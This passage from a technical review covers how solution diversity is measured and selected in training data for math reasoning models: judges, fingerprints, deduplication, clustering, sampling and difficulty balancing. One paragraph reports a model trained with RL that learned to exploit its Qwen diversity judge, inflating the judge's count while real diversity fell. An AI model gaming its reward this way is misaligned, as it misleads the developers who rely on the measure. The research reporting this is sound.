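The judge also agreed with human labels on only 78 of 100 pairs, half labelled different and half the same. It called 13 of the 50 same-method pairs different, and that 26% error rate is close to the 27% success rate for random picks. If it made this error at a similar rate in the main test, randomly chosen pairs may almost never have used different strategies.

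Qwen3-14B wrote the summaries behind RPD and also judged the chosen pairs with those summaries in view, so a misleading summary could influence both RPD and the judgments. The judge's instructions also conflict. It must assume that all the solutions share a high-level strategy and look for differences within that strategy, but call two solutions different only if they make completely distinct high-level strategic choices.

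None of these measures checks whether the solutions are right. In Ju and colleagues' other showcase pair, the problem is to find the largest real a for which ax = x³ + 1 has a real solution. One solution treats a as a function of x and uses calculus, and the other looks for the point where a line touches a curve. RPD rates the two as very different, but the problem is faulty because a cubic equation always has a real solution, so there is no largest a.

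### Fingerprinting the route

Long reasoning solutions can differ in their mathematical content and in how often they check a result, try an idea or backtrack. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, call the sequence of reasoning steps in a solution its route and describe it with a fingerprint, a fixed-length vector that a rule-based program computes.

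The program splits the solution at blank lines, sentence boundaries and words that signal a turn in the reasoning. It then gives each piece the label of the first rule that matches. The ten labels for general reasoning data are setup, computation, deduction, verification, backtracking, exploration, backward reasoning, decomposition, commentary and conclusion.

The program counts how often each type of step follows each other type in the sequence of labels. It also builds a tree, in which an ordinary step attaches to the current point and becomes the new current point. An exploration opens a branch, while a verification attaches to the current point without changing which point is current. When the solution backtracks, the program attaches the step to an earlier point in the tree.

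The next stage turns these structures into numbers, such as the share of each step type, the frequency of each transition, the shape of the tree and the labels along its paths. The program rescales each feature by its mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in the whole pool of solutions:

$$z_j = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{f_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}, -5, 5\right)$$

Clipping limits the influence of extreme values. For most of the datasets, multiplying the vector by a fixed random matrix then shortens it, a standard technique that roughly preserves distances. The difference between two routes is the straight-line distance between their fingerprints.

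Because of the rescaling, the distance between two solutions depends on the rest of the pool. A solution with five verification steps scores 3 on that feature in a pool with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, but 0 in a pool with a mean of 5.

The ten general labels don't describe any mathematics. Solutions 1 and 3 of the babysitting problem both consist of two computations and an answer, so their fingerprints would differ only where their wording triggers different rules. Similarly, a geometry solution that uses coordinates and one that uses angles and similar triangles could look alike if both set up the problem, compute and check in the same order. Zhang and colleagues use more specific labels where a dataset provides them. For the mathematics benchmark OMEGA, the labels include factoring, geometry and differentiation, along with one of 32 strategies.

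They acknowledge that distances between fingerprints can also reflect wording. A rule for detecting checks may miss one phrased in an unusual way, or count one where a writer merely says "let me verify" and moves on. Fingerprinting has the great advantage of taking little compute. Fingerprinting about 2.1 million solutions and selecting from them took around three hours on one CPU node. Ju and colleagues report about 1.7 seconds per solution for their method. At that rate, a pool of the same size would take more than 900 hours.

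### Asking people about the approach

None of these scores guarantees that a mathematician would call two solutions different. Lee and colleagues therefore started from human judgement. They count two solutions as different approaches if the solutions differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools (such as algebra and geometry), in how they set up the problem (for instance, with an auxiliary function instead of direct substitution), or in their viewpoint (such as coordinate and synthetic geometry).

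They applied this definition to 80 pairs of correct solutions, four pairs for each of 20 problems from the MATH training set. Seventeen annotators with degrees in engineering-related fields labeled the pairs, with two independent labels per pair. The two labels agreed for 64 pairs, or 80%, and the researchers settled the other 16 themselves. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time if each called half the pairs different, so 80% is well above chance but far from unanimous.

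GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, matched the final labels on 68 of the 80 pairs (85%). It disagreed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the two annotators had agreed, but it matched the researchers' ruling on only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs. The judge was therefore reliable on clear cases but no better than chance on hard ones. The reference labels for the hard cases are one group's decisions about borderline questions.

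Lee and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to repeat the stages that rely on a judge and reached the same conclusions. But a judge that works for measurement can fail as a training target. They used reinforcement learning to reward a 3-billion-parameter model for solutions that a Qwen judge placed in different groups. By that judge's count, the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.03 to 1.66. By the count of GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training, it fell from 2.30 to 1.43. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the diversity reward had left GPT-5.2's count at 1.79. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to exploit the Qwen judge's preferences.

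### Shared content and paraphrase

Lee and colleagues used the human labels to examine why bigram distance and embedding distance can go wrong. In one example, two solutions both use the discriminant of a quadratic but arrange the algebra differently. A third uses another method with notation much like the second's. Both measures rate the first and second solutions as further apart than the second and third.

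One cause is what Lee and colleagues call shared scaffolding, the material that most correct solutions to a problem contain whatever their approach. For example, solutions 2 and 3 of the babysitting problem both mention Weng, babysitting, the numbers 12, 50 and 60, and a final answer of 10. Lee and colleagues measured the proportion of overlapping words among the correct solutions to each problem, then split the problems at the median, 61.2%. Both distances were much worse at telling same-approach pairs from different-approach pairs on the problems with high overlap, presumably because the words that reveal the method were a smaller part of the text.

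Paraphrase causes the opposite error by making the same approach look different. Lee and colleagues had each solution rewritten both lightly and heavily without changing its approach. The light rewrite changed local wording or notation, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. The heavy rewrite also changed the presentation, for example from wordy to compact. After light rewriting, same-approach pairs were further apart than the original different-approach pairs, and heavy rewriting added little to the distance. Choosing the pairs with the largest text or embedding distances may therefore mostly select for differences in style.

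### When both sets contain several approaches

A developer may also want to compare whole sets of solutions. Lee and colleagues tested whether five measures could do this: n-gram distance, Self-BLEU, embedding distance, the proportion of unique equations, and RPD. They used 469 MATH problems for which they had confirmed at least three workable approaches. GPT-5.2 grouped the correct solutions to each problem by approach, and they drew two sets of equal size, one with more approaches than the other. The test repeats this B times and records how often a measure D gives the more varied set the higher score:

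$$C(D) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\left[D(S_{\text{high}}^{(b)}) > D(S_{\text{low}}^{(b)})\right]$$

Guessing gives about 0.5. All five measures did well at distinguishing a set with one approach from a set with two, but considerably worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. The pattern held for solutions from three different base models.

We should expect some of this loss from the design. The main results use sets of four solutions, which contain six pairs. The number of pairs that combine different approaches is zero when all four solutions share an approach, four when two solutions come from each of two approaches, five with three approaches, and six with four. Going from one approach to two therefore changes four pairs, while each further approach changes only one. A measure that averages noisy distances over pairs would be less reliable on these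 later comparisons even if it distinguished approaches fairly well. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with other ways of combining the distances, so averaging is probably not the whole explanation.

In practice, these measures can detect when a problem's solutions are not all alike, but they are unreliable for judging whether a fourth solution adds anything to three that already differ. The comparison predates the route fingerprint and does not include it.

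### Which differences matter for training

Suppose Solution 2 also included a check, 0.2 × 60 = 12, confirming that the pay per minute matches the hourly rate. Its equation list would change, so it would count as a new solution. Its route would also change, because it now includes a verification. RPD would stay near zero if the check appeared as an additional step in the summary, and a judge comparing approaches would consider them the same. A developer who wants the model to learn to check its own work has a reason to keep both versions, but for one who wants a second way to solve the problem, the check mostly adds length.

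Reordered equations are a similar case. Ju and colleagues instruct their judge not to count a different order of calculation as a real difference, or the use of substitution instead of elimination to solve equations. Yuan and colleagues valued different orders because a model might otherwise not learn that they are interchangeable. This is plausible for a model that solves only a third of grade-school problems, but much less so for one that already handles competition mathematics. Yuan and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the reordered solutions by training on a set without them.

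The case for counting solutions as different when their approaches differ is stronger if the model will make many attempts at each problem. Lee and colleagues compared equally large sets of attempts that covered different numbers of approaches but had the same expected accuracy per attempt. Sets with more approaches did better on pass@k, on majority voting and when another model picked the best answer, probably because attempts with the same approach tend to fail together, even if their equations are in a different order. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, however, they found that teaching a model to look for several approaches helped mainly on problems where it could carry out the alternatives.

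Strict criteria also leave fewer solutions to train on. Ju and colleagues used a language model to examine about 1,600 problems with at least ten solutions each. For 58% of the problems, the model classified all the solutions as following essentially the same strategy. A developer who requires different strategies would keep only one solution to each of those problems, but might keep several if different lists of equations were enough.

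## Removing duplicates and selecting a varied set

A measure of difference usually compares two solutions at a time, so a developer also needs a procedure for deciding, from those comparisons, which solutions to keep. Different procedures can produce quite different training sets from the same solutions and the same measure, because some favour typical solutions and others favour unusual ones.

### Duplicate problems and duplicate solutions

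"Deduplication" can refer to problems or to solutions. Removing duplicate problems means finding problems that repeat or reword each other and keeping one of them. Removing duplicate solutions means keeping every problem but dropping repeated solutions to it. Ju and colleagues similarly distinguish inter-problem diversity (a broad mix of problems) from intra-problem diversity (several ways of solving one problem). They point out that most work on choosing training data has dealt with inter-problem diversity.

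A fine-tuning file usually stores each problem-solution pair as its own row, so a problem with five distinct solutions fills five rows. Removing rows with a repeated question deletes four of them. Removing only rows that match in full keeps all five, but it also keeps any reworded copy of the question, along with all of that copy's solutions.

Comparing whole rows also mixes variety in questions with variety in solutions. Some of the selection methods that Zhang and colleagues tested for comparison turn an entire conversation, including the question, into one vector and choose vectors that are far apart. Rows about different questions will usually be farther apart than rows with different solutions to the same question, so these methods probably select mainly for varied questions.

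### One solution per equation list

Yuan and colleagues removed duplicate solutions one problem at a time. Their program goes through the correct solutions in order and turns each one's list of equations into a string. With a semicolon between the calculations, the first babysitting solution becomes 12/60=0.2;0.2×50=10.

If the string is new, the program keeps the solution and records the string. If it has seen the string before, it has to choose between two wordings of the same calculations. It adds up the edit distances from each wording to all the other solutions kept so far. The new solution r replaces the old one s if

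$$\sum_{t \in R,\, t \neq s} L(r, t) > \sum_{t \in R,\, t \neq s} L(s, t)$$

where R is the set of solutions kept so far and L is the edit distance. Yuan and colleagues wanted the most dissimilar solutions because they expected variety to improve generalization.

Suppose four tickets cost 3 dollars each and a model writes four very short solutions for the total cost. The program handles them as follows:

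| Incoming solution | Equation list | Action | Kept afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "4×3=12" | 4×3=12 | New list, so keep A | A |
| B: "3+3+3+3=12" | 3+3+3+3=12 | New list, so keep B | A, B |
| C: "3×4=12" | 3×4=12 | New list, so keep C | A, B, C |
| D: "Cost: 4×3=12" | 4×3=12 | Same list as A, so compare A and D | D, B, C |

In the last step, A is 6 edits from B and 2 from C, for a total of 8. D is 8 edits from each, for a total of 16, so D replaces A. D differs from A only in the label "Cost:", which adds no mathematics. The edit distance between two texts is never smaller than the difference in their lengths, so this rule will often select a longer wording.

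The result can also depend on the order of the solutions. If D arrives immediately after A, there are no other solutions to compare them with, so both sums are zero. D's total is not larger than A's, so the program discards D and, after adding B and C, ends with A, B and C. The program always keeps exactly one solution per equation list, so the order can change which wording it keeps but not the number of solutions.

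In the pool of samples from several models, if a weak model and a strong one produced the same equation list, the program chose between their wordings by edit distance, regardless of which model wrote them.

The published set sizes suggest that the program compared the sampled solutions only with each other, not with the human-written ones. With one attempt per problem, LLaMA-7B's data had an average of 1.17 distinct equation lists per problem. One attempt can't produce more than one list, so this average must include the human-written solution. Over 7,473 problems, that average gives about 8,700 distinct solutions, but the training set had about 12,000. The remaining 3,300 (roughly) presumably repeat the calculations of the human-written solution. With 100 attempts the surplus is about 8,000, or roughly one repeat per problem, so the deduplicated set still contained some duplicates by the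 program's own criterion.

### Exact matches and thresholds

The most cautious procedure deletes a solution only if its text is identical to one already kept. Zhang and colleagues do this for OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark, before selecting from its pool of solutions. How much this removes depends heavily on solution length. If two samples have a 99% chance of agreeing at each token, two solutions of 130 tokens, about the average in the 2023 work, would be identical 27% of the time, while two solutions of 10,000 tokens would be identical about once in 10⁴⁴ times.

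Fuzzy matching instead treats two solutions as duplicates if their distance is below a threshold. This catches small changes of wording, but it doesn't divide solutions into clear groups. Suppose the threshold is 0.10, A and C are each 0.08 from B, and A and C are 0.15 from each other. A program that processes A first will keep A, delete B and keep C. If it processes B first, it will delete both A and C. Unlike with equation lists, the order affects how many solutions are kept. A program can avoid this by grouping all solutions linked by a chain of matches below the threshold, but a long chain can join two solutions that have little in common.

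Choosing the threshold is harder still, because with full-text embeddings a developer has to accept either many paraphrases or the loss of real alternatives. In Ju and colleagues' example, two clearly different solutions to a polynomial problem had embeddings only 0.015 apart, so a threshold of 0.02 would delete one of them. A threshold of 0.015 or lower would keep both, but it would also keep both solutions in more than half of all the pairs they measured. Most of those pairs probably do not contain different strategies, since few randomly chosen pairs did.

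No threshold can separate paraphrases from alternative solutions if the paraphrases are farther apart than the alternatives, as they were in Lee and colleagues' rewording test. A better distance measure would reduce this problem.

### Clusters and caps

Clustering needs no threshold because the developer fixes the number of groups in advance. The common k-means method starts with K centres and assigns each solution's vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The developer can keep the solution nearest to each centre, which gives K fairly typical solutions.

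The drawback is that k-means generally produces K groups regardless of how many approaches there are. If K = 4 and every solution uses the same approach, it will divide paraphrases into four groups. This would happen often if a developer used the same K for every problem, since many problems have solutions that all follow one approach.

Clusters can also rest on how a solution would affect training. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, group examples by a model's loss on them, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. For solution i, with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, they calculate

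$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{1000} -\log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}, \theta)$$

over the first 1,000 tokens, where θ stands for the model's weights. They repeat this with several altered copies of the model. To make the copies, they take the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights and push the weights progressively farther that way, with some random noise. The losses are hard to tell apart in the ordinary model but spread out in these copies. By the last copy, the average loss is about three times its normal value.

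Each solution then has a short list of losses, and Jin and colleagues cluster these lists and sample from the clusters. They prove that, if the loss changes smoothly enough, examples with similar lists have similar gradients, so they would change the model's weights in similar ways. In tests on medical and mathematical reasoning, their full method, which also filters out easy problems, beat existing selection methods by up to 1.7%.

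The method is meant to select a varied set of examples from many problems, and it may work less well for choosing among solutions to one problem. Two solutions can begin with the same setup and only change approach after the first 1,000 tokens. They can also be equally hard to predict for unrelated reasons.

A much simpler method is to cap how many solutions each problem can contribute, so that easy problems don't dominate the training set. One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments used solutions from a single model and capped each problem at eight. A problem solved on all 100 attempts would then contribute eight solutions, while one solved only three times would still contribute all three.

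A cap takes no account of content unless a developer combines it with some measure of difference. If 95 of the 100 solutions use one approach and five use another, a random choice of eight will miss the rarer approach with probability

$$\binom{95}{8} \Big/ \binom{100}{8} \approx 0.65$$

Removing duplicates before applying the cap makes this loss less likely.

### Adding the most distant solution

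Greedy selection builds a set one solution at a time, always adding the candidate that differs most from those already chosen. Ju and colleagues use this method with RPD, their step-by-step measure, to choose three solutions for each of 100 problems.

They first choose the problems. For each problem P with k solutions, they average the distance from every solution to the others and take the largest average as the problem's score:

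$$\mathrm{Score}(P) = \max_{1 \le i \le k} \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} D(S_i, S_j)$$

Suppose a problem has ten solutions, nine of them identical and one at a distance of 0.40 from the rest. The average distance over all 45 pairs is 0.08, because 36 of the pairs have a distance of zero. But the score is 0.40, because it depends on the most unusual solution. Ju and colleagues chose this formula to find problems with any alternative approach, even a rare one.

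For each chosen problem, one selection method repeatedly adds the solution with the highest average distance from those already selected. This can select a near-copy of a solution already in the set. Suppose A and B are already in the set and are 0.40 apart. Candidate C is 0.20 from both, so its average distance is 0.20. Candidate D is almost the same as B. It is 0.02 from B and 0.40 from A, so its average distance is 0.21. The method adds D, even though C would add more variety.

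Farthest-point selection avoids this by adding the solution whose distance to its nearest chosen solution is largest. That distance is 0.20 for C and 0.02 for D, so the program adds C. The method's weakness is that it picks extreme cases early. For example, if five solutions lie along a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the program starts at 3, it will choose 10 next.

Yuan and colleagues also chose distant solutions when training a model to revise its own answers. Each training example paired a sampled solution with the human-written one. With randomly sampled solutions, revision raised accuracy only from 35.90% to 36.09%, and using more samples made the results worse. When they chose the sample with the largest edit distance from the human-written solution, the revising model consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning. They suspected that samples for the training problems resembled the human-written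 solutions more closely than samples for new problems would. Choosing distant samples may therefore have helped by making the training examples more like the answers the model would revise on new problems, which is a different benefit from showing the model several ways to solve a problem.

### Selecting from a large pool

Zhang and colleagues combine clustering with farthest-point selection. Their method works on all the solutions in a domain, such as mathematics or code, rather than problem by problem. It first divides the solution budget as evenly as possible between domains, then uses k-means to group the route fingerprints in each domain. For a training set of 100,000 solutions, it uses about 40,000 clusters in total.

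Each cluster gets a share of the budget in proportion to its size, rounded down, but never less than one solution. Any places left over go to the clusters that lost the most from rounding. For example, if a domain has 1,000 solutions in clusters of 600, 300, 95 and 5, a budget of 100 gives them 60, 30, 9 and 1 places.

Within each cluster, the program starts with the solution nearest to the cluster's average fingerprint. It then adds the solution that is farthest from its nearest chosen neighbour:

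$$\arg\max_{i \in C \setminus S}\ \min_{j \in S}\ \|\phi_i - \phi_j\|$$

where C is the cluster, S is the set already chosen from it and $\phi_i$ is the fingerprint of solution i. It repeats this until the cluster has used its places.

Dividing the budget by cluster size keeps common approaches in the training set. Farthest-point selection over a whole domain would take many more solutions from the sparse edges of the pool. Zhang and colleagues used that method as a baseline on one dataset, and the clustered version scored higher on average after reinforcement learning.

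Solutions that take rare routes are still much more likely to be selected. One pool had 1,353,746 solutions for 100,000 places, so a solution in an average cluster had about a 7% chance of selection. A solution alone in its cluster was always selected, because every cluster received at least one place.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the varied sets with low-variety sets, which they built from the solutions nearest to the average fingerprint. In one comparison, each set had 50,000 solutions to puzzles and other automatically checkable tasks. Solutions to the same problem were 2.3 times as far apart in the varied set. But the solutions to a problem used a similar number of broader reasoning patterns, such as checking or dividing a problem into parts, with about 32 in the varied set and 31 in the low-variety set. The selection seems mainly to have changed how solutions order and repeat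 their steps.

It also changed how solutions were distributed across problems. The varied set contained 5,910 problems with at least two solutions, while the other set contained 10,482. The two sets have the same solution budget, but this difference in distribution could partly explain any difference in results.

The method's clearest advantage is that it needs no GPU time. On pools of about two million solutions, selecting by embeddings took 175 to 232 GPU-hours, and selecting by approximate gradients took 64 to 92. Both require a language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters to process every candidate. RPD needs even more compute.

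Measures that use embeddings or gradients take more computation but don't necessarily select better solutions. Jin and colleagues argue that when solutions are very long, these measures mostly pick up length, verbosity and style. Zhang and colleagues' versions also used only part of each long solution. The embedding model processed at most 8,192 tokens, and the gradient method used 128 token positions.

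### Unusual solutions with wrong reasoning

Selecting for variety can increase the share of solutions with faulty reasoning, even when every solution has the right answer. Sound solutions to an easy problem tend to repeat the same few calculations, so deduplication removes most of them. Faulty solutions are more likely to be kept because they contain unusual steps.

The effect could be large. Suppose 5% of LLaMA-7B's 53.3 correct solutions per problem, or about 2.7, used faulty reasoning and each had a unique equation list. Deduplication would keep all of them, and they would make up about half of the 5.25 solutions left. This is an extreme case, because some faulty solutions would share their calculations with others.

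Yuan and colleagues describe the solutions that passed their filters as similar in quality to human-written ones, but only when commenting on a few printed examples. They print solutions to two problems, and for one of these, two of the three solutions contain the cancelling errors described earlier. Their training results are more reassuring, because models trained on the deduplicated sets did about as well as those trained on every correct sample. However, any benefit from giving hard problems more weight could have hidden some harm from faulty reasoning.

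The risk is greater when answers aren't checked. Ju and colleagues had no reference answers for their problems. They used a language model to remove unclear problems and solutions without a final answer, which reduced 10,000 problems to 1,600. A complete solution with a wrong answer could still pass this filter. Such a solution might well be the most unusual one for its problem, which would raise the problem's score and make the solution a strong candidate for the training set.

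Zhang and colleagues checked answers for the pools they generated themselves, but used three published datasets as released. Some of their fingerprints include features for circular reasoning and abandoned approaches. A solution with circular reasoning can therefore look more distinctive than a sound one, which would make farthest-point selection more likely to choose it.

A developer could reduce the risk by keeping an unusual route only if it appears in at least two independent samples, since a chance combination of errors is less likely to recur. This would also remove some good solutions that the teacher rarely finds. Researchers could measure the problem directly by grading the reasoning in random samples from the pool and from the selected set, then comparing the error rates.

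## Obtaining more distinct solutions per problem

Selection is limited to the solutions a teacher has already produced. Sampling the teacher more often can add distinct solutions, but each extra attempt is less likely than the last to produce a new one.

### Why repeated sampling slows down

Suppose a model's correct solutions to a problem fall into several types, under whatever criterion the developer uses, and type i makes up a share $p_i$ of them. The chance that k correct samples all miss type i is $(1-p_i)^k$. Adding up the chances of seeing each type at least once gives the expected number of types:

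$$E[D_k] = \sum_i \left(1 - (1-p_i)^k\right)$$

If solutions fall into four types with shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, 4 samples contain about 1.95 types on average, 16 contain 3.09 and 64 contain 3.92. The chance that a sample is a new type falls from 17% for the fifth sample to 5% for the seventeenth.

Here k counts correct solutions. It can count all attempts instead if $p_i$ is the chance that an attempt is both correct and of type i. If half of the attempts fail, 16 attempts yield about 2.48 types instead of 3.09.

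In practice nobody knows the shares, so Lee and colleagues estimate the expected number from a larger sample. They collect M correct solutions, sort them into groups of sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots$, and calculate how many groups a random draw of N would include on average:

$$\sum_i \left(1 - \binom{M-n_i}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}\right)$$

Each term is the pass@k formula with only one type counted as a success. For 20 solutions split into types of 14, 4, 1 and 1, a draw of four contains 2.02 types on average. This is slightly more than 1.95 because the same solution cannot be drawn twice.

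Yuan and colleagues counted the distinct solutions per problem on GSM8K, treating two solutions as distinct if their equation lists differed. Their counts apparently include the human-written solution.

| Attempts per problem | Distinct solutions, LLaMA-7B | Distinct solutions, LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 1.74 | 1.28 |
| 12 | 2.20 | 1.46 |
| 25 | 2.93 | 1.77 |
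| 50 | 3.94 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 5.25 | 2.78 |

For LLaMA-7B, the second and third attempts at each problem added about one new equation list per 7 attempts, while the last 50 added one per 38.

Going from 25 to 50 attempts added 1.01 distinct solutions per problem, and going from 50 to 100 added 1.31. Yuan and colleagues concluded that finding more distinct solutions takes exponentially more samples and that each problem has an upper limit. If the number of samples needed grew exponentially, each doubling of the attempts would add about the same number of solutions, so the slowdown is milder than they concluded, at least up to 100 attempts. The number of distinct solutions also doesn't level off, as it would if each problem had only four types of solution. LLaMA-7B must have a long tail of equation lists that it rarely generates.

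That tail may be worth less than its length suggests, because a rare list can be a reordered sum, a different rounding or a mistake that happens to reach the right answer. Counting by approach gives much smaller numbers. On problems chosen for having at least three workable approaches, Lee and colleagues found an average of 2.30 approaches among 16 correct solutions from Qwen2.5-3B and 1.96 among 16 from the larger Qwen2.5-7B. A stronger teacher can therefore produce less varied solutions, as LLaMA-33B also did compared with smaller LLaMA models.

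Many problems may not have several workable approaches. Lee and colleagues found at least three for 48.6% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, 32.9% of MATH training problems, and 0.7% of GSM8K test problems. The GSM8K figure is probably too low, because their procedure first discards problems whose solutions average fewer than 300 tokens, and solutions to its grade-school problems are short.

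### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature makes rare solution types more common. Suppose one token decides the solution type, and the four shares above apply at a temperature of 0.7. At 1.0 they become about 0.58, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.09, and the expected number of types after 16 correct samples rises from 3.09 to 3.55. In a real solution, the temperature affects every token, including those where any deviation is a mistake.

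When Yuan and colleagues raised LLaMA-33B's temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, the model produced 72% more distinct solutions and only 7% fewer correct ones. It still produced fewer distinct solutions than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did at 0.7.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) went much further in *DART-Math*, testing temperatures from 0.3 to 1.8 with DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a model trained specifically for mathematics. At higher temperatures, the model needed fewer samples to find correct solutions to a given share of the problems, but settings above 1.0 differed little, and from 1.7 the output became nonsense. They chose 1.6. Such a high temperature probably worked only because they also used top-p sampling, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

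The best temperature therefore depends on the model. It also depends on how answers are checked, because a higher temperature can raise the share of correct answers that have wrong reasoning, as Zelikman and colleagues suspected in the STaR paper.

### Pooling several models

Sampling from several models can yield more distinct solutions, because a solution that one model rarely writes may be common in another's output. If a second model produces the same four types but with the shares in reverse order, eight correct samples from each model yield 3.78 types on average, compared with 3.09 for sixteen from either model alone.

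Yuan and colleagues saw the same effect when they merged solutions from four models. Each model alone produced a little over five distinct solutions per problem, while the merged set had 12.84. In the larger pool that included LLaMA-33B, about two thirds of the equation lists were each found by only one of the five models.

The pool of four models also had four times as many attempts as any single model. If LLaMA-7B's count of distinct solutions kept growing along the same curve, 400 attempts from that model alone would give around nine per problem. On this rough estimate, about half of the increase from 5.25 to 12.84 came from extra sampling and half from mixing models. Yuan and colleagues did not test this by sampling one model 400 times.

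Pooling small models also used compute efficiently. By the paper's estimates, sampling from all four took about 8.0 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations, 16% more than the 6.9 × 10¹⁸ for 100 attempts per problem from LLaMA-33B, but produced more than four times as many distinct solutions. Training on the pooled solutions also raised accuracy, although that gain is hard to interpret because the solutions came from a mixture of teachers.

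### Asking for a different method

A prompt can specify which method a solution should use, rather than leaving the choice to chance as sampling does. Lee and colleagues used this technique to find problems that can be solved in several ways. They asked GPT-5.2 for four different plans per problem, each with a title, a core idea and three to eight steps but no final answer. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, then wrote eight solutions following each plan. Lee and colleagues instructed it to stop and report a mismatch if the plan didn't work, rather than switch to another method. They kept a plan if at least one of its eight solutions was correct, then used GPT-5.2 to check that the remaining plans really differed.

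Running this on all 7,500 MATH training problems cost about $110 in GPT-5.2 fees and yielded 2,469 problems with at least three approaches. On 50 human-labeled problems, 96% of the plans or problems that the final check accepted were sound, and the check accepted 87% of the sound ones.

A developer could use the same procedure to write training data, and would then know which method each solution was supposed to use. The procedure depends heavily on the model that proposes the plans. When GPT-4o-mini followed plans from GPT-5.2, spreading 16 attempts over four approaches instead of one raised its pass@16 from 83.9% to 89.2%. When it followed its own plans, pass@16 rose only from 84.6% to 86.7%. These results are for answering questions rather than training, but they suggest that a model's own list of alternatives is less useful than a stronger model's.

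A developer can also request several solutions in one prompt. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write three complete solutions in one response, each using a clearly different method. The model has its earlier solutions in context as it writes the next one, which independent sampling doesn't allow. The drawback is that all three must be correct for the developer to keep the whole response, as Lee and colleagues did.

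### Giving hard problems more attempts

Even with any of these techniques, solutions to easy problems pass the answer check more often, so easy problems are overrepresented among the solutions kept.

Tong and colleagues found this imbalance in MetaMathQA, a widely used synthetic dataset. Level 5, the hardest of the five MATH levels, has more training problems than any other level. But in the part of MetaMathQA made by resampling answers to MATH problems, only 10.5% of the solutions were for Level 5 problems, and 51.1% of Level 5 problems had no solutions.

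To correct it, they proposed two rules, Uniform and Prop2Diff. Under Uniform, the teacher attempts each problem until it has 40 correct solutions. Under Prop2Diff, the target number of correct solutions is proportional to the share of attempts that fail, rising to 192 for the hardest problems, and every problem gets at least one. The table shows roughly what the rules require, compared with a fixed 100 attempts.

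| Attempts that fail | Correct solutions from 100 attempts | Uniform: correct solutions (attempts needed) | Prop2Diff: correct solutions (attempts needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 40 (44) | 19 (21) |
| 50% | 50 | 40 (80) | 96 (192) |
| 90% | 10 | 40 (400) | 173 (1,730) |
| 99% | 1 | 40 (4,000) | 190 (19,000) |

A limit on attempts per problem stops the program from running forever on a problem that is too hard or has a wrong reference answer. With a limit of 2,048, over 90% of problems reached the Uniform target, using around 5 million samples in total. Prop2Diff needed a limit of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million samples to reach its target for the same share of problems. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples, which took about 160 A100 GPU-days, to build two datasets of about 590,000 solutions each. In the Prop2Diff set, a Level 5 problem has 107 solutions on average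 and a GSM8K problem has 8.5.

They compared these datasets with an ordinary one of the same size, which they made with the same teacher and an equal number of attempts per problem. The scores are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Student | Equal attempts | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
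| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two weaker students gained 4.5 points from Prop2Diff with the same solution budget. The gain was larger on hard problems. Llama3-8B improved from 39.7% to 46.6% on MATH but fell from 81.7% to 81.1% on GSM8K. The stronger students gained about one point. Tong and colleagues suspected that these models had already learned most of what they could from the GSM8K and MATH training problems.

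Part of the benefit could have come from including more hard problems, since giving every problem the same number of attempts had solved only 62.9% of Level 5 problems, while the new rules solved 99.1%. To test this, Tong and colleagues made sure every problem in the ordinary dataset had at least one sampled solution. This made little difference on MATH, so hard problems seem to need many solutions each, though the experiment didn't test whether those solutions need to differ. It shows that experimenters who change the number of solutions per problem also need to account for the mix of difficulties, because that mix alone can change accuracy by several points.

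Searching this hard for correct answers also increases the risk of accepting lucky ones. Suppose 0.2% of attempts at any problem reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. On a problem that the teacher solves half the time, these lucky attempts make up 0.4% of the solutions that pass the check. On a problem with a 1% pass rate, they make up 20%. Tong and colleagues checked only final answers, so their hardest problems probably have the least reliable solutions.

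Their rules date from 2024, but some later projects still made the same number of attempts at every problem. Aryabhata's developers, for instance, made four attempts at each question in 2025. In one of their 2026 experiments, Zhang and colleagues capped the number of solutions at eight per problem. A cap reduces the same imbalance with much less compute by removing extra solutions to easy problems, but it cannot supply solutions to problems that the teacher has not yet solved.

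### Sampling more from a cheaper model

A fixed budget buys more attempts from a small model than from a large one. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, tested whether the extra attempts make up for the lower quality. Generating one token takes about 2P floating-point operations for a model with P parameters. If both models write solutions of the same average length, equal computing cost means

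$$S_{\text{small}} = \frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}}\, S_{\text{large}}$$

where S is the number of attempts per problem. Google's Gemma2-9B therefore gets three attempts for each one by Gemma2-27B. The assumption of equal length was reasonable for the short solutions of 2024. It is much less safe for reasoning models, whose solutions can differ in length by tens of thousands of tokens.

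On MATH, Bansal and colleagues compared the 9B and 27B models at a low budget (3 attempts per problem for the 9B model and 1 for the 27B) and a high budget (30 and 10). At the low budget, the 9B model solved 11% more problems at least once and produced 86% more unique correct solutions per problem. At the high budget, the differences were 6% and 125%.

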